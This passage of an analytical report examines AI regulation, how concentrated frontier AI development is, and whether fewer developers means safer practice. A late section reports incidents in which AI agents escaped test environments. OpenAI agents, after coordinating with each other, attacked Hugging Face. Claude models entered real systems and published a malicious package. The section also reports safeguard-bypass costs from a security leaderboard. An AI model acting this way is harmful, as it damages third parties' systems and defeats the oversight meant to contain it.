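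This form would help small firms most, because they would need to learn only one set of rules. Governments are wary of it because developers could move to the most lenient country. They usually insist that the other country's rules be equivalent, so recognition is easiest to obtain where the rules already differ least.

Governments can also share compliance checks while keeping their own rules. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, a manufacturer still has to meet the separate requirements of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, but one audit can cover all five.

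| Arrangement | Duplicated duties | Conflicting duties | Market closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition of rules | Removes them | Removes them if a government waives its own rule | No effect unless the government also opens its market |
| Shared audits | Removes repeated checks | No effect | No effect |
| Single federal rule | Removes them between states | Removes them between states | No effect on foreign markets |

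Some AI laws allow limited, one-way recognition of other rules. California can designate a federal law or guidance document with incident-reporting standards at least equivalent to its own, and a developer that follows it then meets the state's incident-reporting duty. The Illinois act goes further. Under it, a developer can meet all of the act's requirements by following designated federal rules, provided that those rules include equivalent audits. In both states, a developer that chooses this option and breaks the federal rule also breaks the state law. Compliance with another state's law or with the EU's does not count under either act, and Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive AI law that either state could designate.

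A separate Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would have let developers meet the state's publication requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. Developers would also have had to meet the publication requirements to be shielded from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. The frontier law that Illinois enacted has no such provision for EU rules.

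Shared audits may become more useful if other governments copy the Illinois audit requirement. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the draft Great American AI Act would have the federal government license auditors, and that Virginia has told officials to study a similar system. Suppose three states each required a $2 million annual audit. A shared audit costing $2.5 million would save the giant $3.5 million a year, but it would save the newcomer nothing, because the newcomer is exempt from all three. It would at least reduce the jump in audit costs at the $500 million threshold.

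A single federal rule has the same limitation. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, so there is little duplication to remove. The newcomer has almost no duties under the state laws, so it would be worse off under a federal law that applied all its duties above 10²⁵ operations and had no revenue exemption.

The newcomer would gain more from an agreement between the United States and the EU, since its duties are heaviest in Europe. But because it is exempt at home, it has no safety framework or audit report for European regulators to recognise. It could volunteer for the duties of a large developer and ask the EU to accept the result, but it would then pay most of the costs that the exemption was meant to spare it.

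## How many developers are at the frontier, and what decides it

Exemptions can only help small developers that could reach the frontier in the first place. At the end of 2026, about three companies train the best models, and perhaps ten are within a year of them. The cost of computing power explains this small number far better than the cost of complying with AI laws.

### Counting the frontier

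The strictest count includes only developers whose models have ranked first. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from an American company, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all held first place. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied.

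The top of the market is concentrated, but the lead changes hands often. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months.

A looser count that includes every developer less than a year behind adds Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI.

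The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) varies even more, depending on what the shares measure.

| Shares of | Period | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms or countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model releases, by developer | 2025 | About 490 | 20 |
| Usage on OpenRouter | July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Computing power of five US developers | December 2025 | About 2,220 | 4.5 |
| Revenue of 34 AI start-ups | 2026 | At least 3,960 | 2.5 at most |
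| Frontier model releases, by country | January to July 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 |

The two lowest scores come from Akimitsu, and both understate concentration at the very top. The release count for 2025 includes 164 "frontier" models, far more than could have been close to the best at the time.

Customers of OpenRouter, the routing platform behind the usage figure, are unusually willing to switch between models. On 20 July 2026 its largest provider had 19 percent of usage, and no other provider reached 16 percent. These figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. Direct consumer traffic is far larger than OpenRouter's, according to *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing.

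OpenRouter also measures shares by volume of text, which favours cheap models. Suppose one model costs $1 for a given amount of text and handles 80 percent of the volume, while another costs $15 and handles the other 20 percent. The expensive model accounts for 79 percent of the revenue.

Revenue is much more concentrated than usage. The Decoder reports that 34 AI start-ups had close to $80 billion in combined annual revenue, and that Anthropic and OpenAI took 89 percent of it. Even if the two split that share equally, the HHI would be at least 3,960. The group excludes Google, though, and includes companies such as Perplexity that mainly sell products built on other companies' models.

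The figure for computing power comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much capacity five American developers were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Adding the Chinese developers would lower the score somewhat. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

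Akimitsu's index by country rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones released 68, for an index just over 4,000. Much of the rise therefore comes from the first seven months of 2026, when the sample contained just 23 models. China and the United States clearly dominate, but the 2026 figure could change a good deal once the year is complete.

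### Why so few companies can compete

OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

Future commitments are even larger. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, based on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. The company had $131 billion on hand. Before it has earned anything, a newcomer has to persuade investors that it can compete at that scale.

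Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* examined spending at Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Each of the three companies spent more on computing power than on salaries, marketing and all other costs combined.

High costs lead to a market with few firms when the largest firms can spread them over more customers, but high costs alone aren't enough. Akimitsu credits the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra with the most rigorous account of this in AI. They trace the tendency towards concentration to economies of scale and scope in computing power, data and talent.

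Training is the clearest case of economies of scale. If a model costs $5 billion to train, the training cost per customer is $50 with 100 million customers and $5 with a billion. There are also economies of scope. The same model can write software and answer legal questions, so a developer can enter a new line of business without paying for training again.

Scale also affects who can hire the best researchers. A researcher who makes computing power 10 percent more efficient to use saves $5 billion a year for a developer that spends $50 billion on it, but only $50 million for one that spends $500 million, so the larger developer can justify offering that person far more. The supply of talent may also be tightening. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

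Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) think small developers could get around these advantages. In *Beyond Monoliths*, they propose systems that send each question to the specialised model that handles it best, so that a small company could compete in one field without building a general model. Several of them work for Martian, which develops such systems. Their proposal might bring more companies into the AI market, but a company that trains only a legal model would not be a frontier developer.

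Even well-funded developers can't always get computing power quickly. One company supplies about 86 percent of AI chips, and another does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that turns their parts into working processors. In the United States, the wait to connect a new power plant to the grid is typically about five years.

Renting computing power reduces this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power is used for things other than frontier development. A newcomer with enough money could probably outbid some of those users. SpaceX, which owns the frontier developer SpaceXAI, has begun renting some of its capacity to two rivals, Anthropic and Google, and no AI law caused that change.

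Computing power doesn't guarantee success either. Meta had about a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, yet in February 2026 its best model was more than a year and a half behind the frontier, and several Chinese developers were closer.

### What AI laws cost a frontier developer

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for what the frontier laws cost a frontier developer. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), a South Korean news report, gives an estimate of €29,300 a year for each system under the EU's high-risk rules, which cover uses such as hiring rather than the training of frontier models. At that rate, even a company with a thousand such systems would pay only about €29 million a year.

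Companies have described their compliance work but not said what it costs. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes how Anthropic planned to comply with California's SB 53. The plan covers evaluations for cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, along with measures to reduce those risks and respond to incidents. Anthropic was already doing much of this before the law existed, so the law added only part of the plan's total cost.

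Audit prices are no better known, because the Illinois requirement doesn't begin until 2028. So the invented figure used earlier, $70 million a year for each of five regimes, is still useful as a deliberately high guess. It would pay for 140 compliance staff in each regime at $500,000 a year each.

### The predicted change in the number of firms

The free-entry formula also requires a figure for the developer's other fixed costs. The cost of computing power used to answer customers' questions isn't fixed, because it grows with sales. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between serving customers and research, which includes training. Applying the same split to Anthropic's current spending of nearly $40 billion a year gives a fixed cost of about $20 billion.

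Anthropic's 2023 computing bill of $433 million is a reasonable stand-in for the costs of a developer well below the frontier. The table is based on the assumption that each market would support five firms without AI laws.

| Yearly fixed cost before compliance | Firms with one regime ($70 million) | Firms with five regimes ($350 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 4.99 | 4.95 |
| $433 million | 4.6 | 3.5 |

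Together, all five regimes create about a 5 percent chance of losing the fifth frontier developer. Four fifths of that effect comes from differences between their rules, since a common rule would cost only $70 million. Compliance would have to cost each developer $8.8 billion a year to remove a whole firm.

Well below the frontier, the same compliance cost removes 1.5 of the five firms, and divergence accounts for about 1.1 of that reduction. A real developer of that size would often pay less, because the revenue exemptions in the American state laws might leave it facing the full cost only in the EU. The reduction would then be closer to the 0.4 of a firm in the first column. Many developers of this size could also avoid the EU's frontier duties by training models below its computing threshold.

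These results depend on invented compliance costs, but the frontier result would hold even if those costs were badly wrong. If compliance cost three times as much, it would reduce the number of frontier firms by about 0.15.

Market changes affect the number of developers much more than compliance costs do. Computing costs have tripled or quadrupled each year, but the frontier still has developers because revenue has been growing about as fast. Epoch AI expects that revenue growth to slow. If fixed costs tripled in one year while the number of buyers only doubled, then by the same formula a market that had supported five developers would support 3.9. That loss of 1.1 developers is about 20 times the loss from all the compliance costs in the example.

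The main cost that the formula leaves out is delay. If a new model would bring in $10 billion a year, a fifth of it from Europe, releasing it there 71 days late would cost the developer about $390 million in sales, more than the whole $350 million compliance bill. But that loss rises with the developer's sales, so it would burden a small developer more heavily only if that developer also had to wait longer.

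### Whether closed markets create more developers

The free-entry formula also gives a rough estimate of how large a closed market must be to sustain a local developer. If an open world market supports five frontier developers, a country needs about a ninth of the world's demand to support one on its own. China has about 17 percent of the world economy, which would be enough.

China's share of AI revenue is smaller. Its six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do combined. That revenue wouldn't support even one frontier developer spending at American levels. The Chinese companies survive because they spend much less and because most don't have to cover their costs from AI sales. MiniMax and Z.ai were spending two to three times their revenue when they went public, and neither expected a profit in the foreseeable future.

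DeepSeek would probably exist without China's restrictions on foreign AI services. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer funded it with trading profits and had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone use it. A company trying to profit from a protected home market would be unlikely to do that.

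Alibaba is a harder case. Its shopping business beat eBay in China in the 2000s, when eBay was free to compete there. But its cloud business, which helps pay for its AI models, has had some protection because foreign cloud companies have to work through Chinese partners. The exclusion of American chatbots then left Alibaba more Chinese customers. It would very likely have built AI models anyway, though perhaps not on the same scale.

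Chinese models can also win customers without protection from American competitors. In July 2026, Chinese developers' models accounted for about 66 percent of usage on OpenRouter, where American models were also available. Most of that usage went to cheap open-weight models, which is evidence that these developers can compete on price, but weaker evidence that they could match American spending at the frontier.

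American companies helped reserve the Chinese market for Chinese companies by staying out of it. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024, and Chinese cloud companies immediately offered discounts to its former customers. American chip controls may have created Chinese chip companies, but they left Chinese AI developers with less computing power, and there is little sign that they created any new AI developers.

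Mistral, the best-known European developer, grew in a market that was open to American models throughout. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded it in Paris in 2023, more than a year before the EU's AI Act became law. It has benefited from public investment and from customers who want a European supplier, and the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models gave those customers another reason to want one. But in February 2026 Mistral's best model was almost a year and a half behind the frontier, so its survival adds little to the number of frontier developers.

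South Korea's programme relies on public support rather than a closed market. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, including ones led by LG, SK Telecom and Naver, to build national models. It offered them chips, data and money, and planned to drop the weaker teams over time. LG and Naver had been training large models since 2021, so the programme didn't turn them into developers, but it probably did persuade some companies to keep training their own models instead of adapting someone else's.

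South Korea accounts for less than 2 percent of the world economy. By the same formula, even if it closed its market completely, the government would have to pay more than 80 percent of a frontier developer's fixed costs to keep one in business. That is over $16 billion a year, far more than the programme's budget. Public money on the current scale can support capable national developers some way behind the frontier.

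Open-weight models offer these countries a cheaper option. A company can start from Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, without paying to train its own model. But *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. A national programme could easily get that many, but most start-ups could not.

### Delayed launches in Europe

The most direct evidence on AI rules and competition comes from models that companies released late in Europe or not at all. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of them in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to their release in the United States.

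GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the most common obstacle, especially its limits on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or video were affected more than text-only models. Another nine cases had causes such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

The EU and the UK have broadly the same data protection laws, but the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to AI. When Meta planned to train on its users' public posts, for example, the British regulator settled the matter fairly quickly, while the EU's national authorities waited months for a joint opinion that each of them then had to apply.

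Companies may also have had other motives for delaying products. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that many European policymakers suspected American companies of holding products back to make a political point. The companies said they were being prudent. GovAI relied on public sources to determine the cause of each delay, so its count of regulatory cases may partly reflect what the companies chose to say.

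Some of the best-known delays involved finished products rather than models. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Meta's AI assistant reached the EU 18 months after its US launch and that Google's AI Overviews arrived nine months late. Meta also left Europe out when it released its Llama 4 models in 2025.

These delays hardly changed who was competing at the frontier. Only one involved the best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. It reached European users of Anthropic's web app 71 days late, but European software developers could use it through the API from the first day. Meta had the highest rate, with about 26 percent of its releases late or missing in the EU. This might have helped Mistral compete, but Mistral was further from the frontier by early 2026 than in mid-2024.

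GovAI's sample contains only four large American companies, so it can't show whether small developers had more trouble. The evidence on small companies is weaker. Jones (2025), in *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, describes a survey by a trade group, The App Association. Nearly 60 percent of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their products, but so did 44 percent of small American ones. The difference between European and American rules therefore explains at most about 16 percentage points of the European figure.

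The App Association also says that six in ten start-ups and small companies in the EU and UK have had delayed access to frontier models. Most of these companies build on other developers' models, so the delays wouldn't change the number of frontier developers.

The delays have since become rarer. GovAI found no publicly released model that the four companies delayed or withheld in the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026. It also found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of the earlier delays, although the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period. The European Commission's enforcement powers began only after the study ended. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, explains that the Commission can now evaluate models before release and restrict access to them.

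American restrictions may now be the greater obstacle for European customers. Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos in response to the June 2026 export order. Several of the most powerful models of 2026 also went only to selected organisations, and the EU itself had to wait three months for one of them (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026).

There is little sign that AI laws have driven a frontier developer out of California, the EU or any other market where it was already selling. One study found fewer European venture capital deals after the GDPR, but there does not seem to be an equivalent study for AI laws. Investors have not abandoned the companies with the heaviest legal duties. Anthropic, which has to comply with every frontier law in force in the United States and Europe, had raised $141 billion by October 2026.

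## Fewer rivals and safety culture

The cost of computing power could leave only two or three frontier developers, whatever rules governments adopt, which could benefit safety. A developer with few rivals can delay a model for more testing without losing many customers. It also has larger profits to lose in an accident and can spread the cost of safety research over more sales. These advantages should improve its safety culture, meaning the habits, incentives and authority within an organisation that affect whether people report risks and act on them.

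On the other hand, customers can't punish a careless developer if they have no rival to switch to. Economists have argued for decades over whether having fewer rivals makes firms more or less careful, mostly in banking, and there is some evidence from nuclear plants and airlines.

### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known formal argument that fewer developers are safer. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

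A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0, teams don't care which of them succeeds, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its lead over the second team limits how careful it can be. Call that lead Δ. When the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Undercutting the leader doesn't pay as long as

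s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, it can choose a safety level of 0.6. If it chose 0.8, the second team could win with a safety level of 0.5, giving that team an expected payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.4 if the leader won.

When teams know less, the safety level they choose depends directly on the number of teams. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), and teams that know nothing all choose μ/(en). Safety is capped at 1 in both cases. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 2.

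| What each team knows | 3 teams, e = 1 | 10 teams, e = 1 | 3 teams, e = 0.5 | 10 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 33% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 82% | 25% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 53% | 82% | 32% | 65% |

Three teams are safer than ten in every row of the table, and teams that share more interests are safer than bitter rivals. Teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if that capability is low, whereas a leader that knows everyone's has to take risks whenever the second team is close.

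Extra teams can reduce the danger in one situation, where each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

The model is too simple for these percentages to be forecasts. It has one race with one winner, while AI developers release new models every few months and can lose customers after an accident. It also treats all safety work as a delay, although some of it makes an AI system more reliable and easier to sell. The result for teams that know each other's capabilities is probably the most relevant, because developers can judge roughly where their rivals stand from published test scores.

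### Profits worth protecting

In banking, the argument depends on what a firm would lose by failing. Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) starts from the fact that deposit insurance lets a bank gamble partly at the insurer's expense. A bank that expects years of comfortable profits has a reason not to gamble, because it would lose those profits if it failed.

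Suppose a gamble has a 10 percent chance of closing the bank. If the bank's future profits are worth $900 million, the gamble is worthwhile only if it brings in more than $100 million when it succeeds. If competition has cut those profits to $90 million, the threshold falls to $10 million.

Keeley argued that American banks took more risks as they lost protection from competition. He found that banks with a high market value relative to their assets held more capital and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought they were safer. But a high market value can also come from good management, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of market power.

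Boyd and De Nicolò (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, argued that market power can make banks riskier. A bank with few competitors charges higher interest on its loans. Borrowers who owe more interest need riskier projects to make a profit, so more of them default.

Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) combined the two effects in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* Lower interest rates lead to fewer defaults, but they also reduce the income from borrowers who repay, which covers the losses on those who default. In their model, the risk of bank failure generally follows a U shape. It falls as the first few competitors enter a concentrated market, then rises as further entry reduces margins.

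The argument about loans has no close equivalent in AI, because a developer's customers don't borrow from it. Keeley's argument applies better to AI. A small developer that spends far more than it earns, as MiniMax and Z.ai did before they went public, may have little reason to avoid risk because it has no profits to protect.

Even a very large developer would not bear the full cost of a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this problem, which lawyers call judgment-proofness, among the distortions that can make firms careless. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $5 trillion of damage can lose only $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to worry about the other $4 trillion. A large developer's future profits may also depend on staying ahead of its rivals, in which case larger expected profits give it more reason to hurry.

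Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also thinks developers spend too little on safety research because it has high upfront costs and competitors benefit from the results. Having fewer developers would reduce this problem, since each would keep more of the benefit of its own research. Having only one would largely eliminate the problem, but would also leave the market without competition.

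### Nuclear plants and airlines

From the late 1990s, American utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices, creating something close to an experiment in ownership. The new owners earned more for every extra hour a reactor ran, so critics feared they would neglect safety.

Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that weren't, using measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and some measures improved even though the reactors produced more electricity.

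The sales also consolidated the industry. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, report that the three largest companies came to control a third of US nuclear capacity. They associate deregulation and consolidation with a 10 percent improvement in operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter. An unplanned shutdown costs a reactor's owner money, so owners had some financial incentive to operate safely.

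It is hard to say how much of this came from having fewer owners, because the profit motive changed at the same time. Hausman's measures also don't cover meltdowns, which are too rare to compare between groups of reactors. And the new owners were running existing reactors under a strict federal regulator, while AI developers compete to build systems nobody has operated before.

An earlier change in the same industry improved safety without reducing the number of operators. In 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other utilities, inspect and grade every plant, and INPO announces the grades at a private meeting of the chief executives. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a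 year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s.

INPO deserves only part of the credit, because federal rules also became stricter after the accident and operators gained experience. Peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, until the federal regulator shut the plant down in 1987 after finding operators asleep on duty.

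More than 50 utilities belonged to INPO, so cooperation didn't depend on there being only a few firms. Two other conditions probably helped more. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all the utilities, and most of them sold power in separate territories and had little to hide from each other. In the race model's terms, their enmity was low. An accident at one AI developer could also turn the public against the others, and Trout discusses what an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to the industry's reputation. But unlike most utilities, AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers.

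Airlines competed directly, so they are a better comparison in that respect. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents afterwards, especially the smaller carriers. This fits Keeley's argument, though a struggling airline may just have less money for maintenance and training.

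Yet accident rates kept falling after Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978 and competition increased. Better aircraft and federal safety rules evidently outweighed any harm from thinner margins. Rose's result is therefore a reason to watch the financially weakest firms closely, but it doesn't imply that an industry needs few firms to be safe.

### How AI developers compare

The broadest comparison of AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. In the overall scores, an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

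| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

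Developer size explains most of these scores poorly. The three developers that have led the frontier since 2023 do have the top three scores, which seems to support the view that large developers are safer. But Google is far larger than Anthropic and scores lower. Alibaba, a giant, and Z.ai, a small company that loses money, have almost identical scores. xAI, which SpaceX owns, had about half as much computing power as Anthropic at the end of 2025 and scored a quarter as high.

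Rankings also changed faster than the companies' sizes did. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave each of the top three companies a C+ for its safety framework. By July, Anthropic had risen to a B− and Google DeepMind had fallen to a C.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks, while Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not. Company size may matter because the American state laws require a framework only from large developers. But Mistral, the company from the region with the strictest AI law, ranked last with the reviewers, who told it to publish a full framework.

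A published framework can also leave unclear who has the authority to stop a release, which is the most important question. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group. The Future of Life Institute couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, but the company has enforced an agreement that bars a former insider from criticising it.

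The index relies mostly on company disclosures and acknowledges that this may undervalue safety culture. The five companies that answered its questionnaire also received the five highest scores. They deserve some of that advantage because disclosure helps outsiders catch mistakes, but a secretive company with careful engineers would score badly.

Tests of the models themselves avoid this problem. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while attackers could defeat those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each. Google could afford better safeguards. The gap doesn't seem to come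 from a lack of technology either, since FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a newer comparison that found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Many open-weight models come from smaller developers, but publishing the weights is a business decision that large companies such as Alibaba have also made. If the smaller developers disappeared, the average model might be safer because some of the worst performers were gone, even if the remaining developers were no more careful than before.

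### The largest developers in 2026

The leading companies' safety record in 2026 is mixed. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, from a test environment that was supposed to be secure. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and working together before the attack.

Anthropic began checking its own tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. One model reached a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

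Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some tests that had internet access. In August, the company found the fourth case, from January, while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

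Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists three causes: poor operational security and, in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had the highest safety score in the industry, yet it overlooked a break-in for about seven months. But it also searched widely and published what it found, including that its first search had failed, as a company with a good safety culture should after a mistake.

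Having more than one large developer helped here, because OpenAI's disclosure of its accident prompted Anthropic to look. But the same outside partner had built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases. If several developers rely on one supplier, a single error can affect them all, and their safeguards are less independent than the number of developers suggests.

Competition has also weakened some promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. These four companies are among the largest and richest developers, so having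 money to spend on safety did not stop them from weakening their pledges.

In November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A six-week delay is about half of a three-month lead.

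The delay may improve safety less than its commercial cost suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects this wait, if the company maintains it, to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

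Amodei thinks rivalry can also make companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices help a company recruit staff and win customers, so other companies copy those practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He has an obvious interest in this account, but the mechanism is plausible. It requires other companies that compete for the same people.

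Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this speedup his main objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads others to race too and that the company could set an example from second place. Stuart Russell, one of the experts who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute, likewise says the capabilities race has become "more extreme".

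### Agreements to slow down

If rivalry is the problem, the companies could agree to race less. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki called in November for limits across the industry, using perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, as the common measure. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and put safeguards in place before each step up.

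Economic theory suggests that three companies could keep such an agreement more easily than ten. In the textbook model of a cartel, each of n equal firms gets 1/n of the profit every year while they all comply. A firm that cheats gets the whole profit for one year and nothing afterwards. Complying pays only if a firm values a dollar of next year's profit at no less than 1 − 1/n of a dollar today, which is 67 cents for three firms and 90 cents for ten. Cheating on an AI agreement may be more tempting than in this model, because a secret training run could produce a lasting lead.

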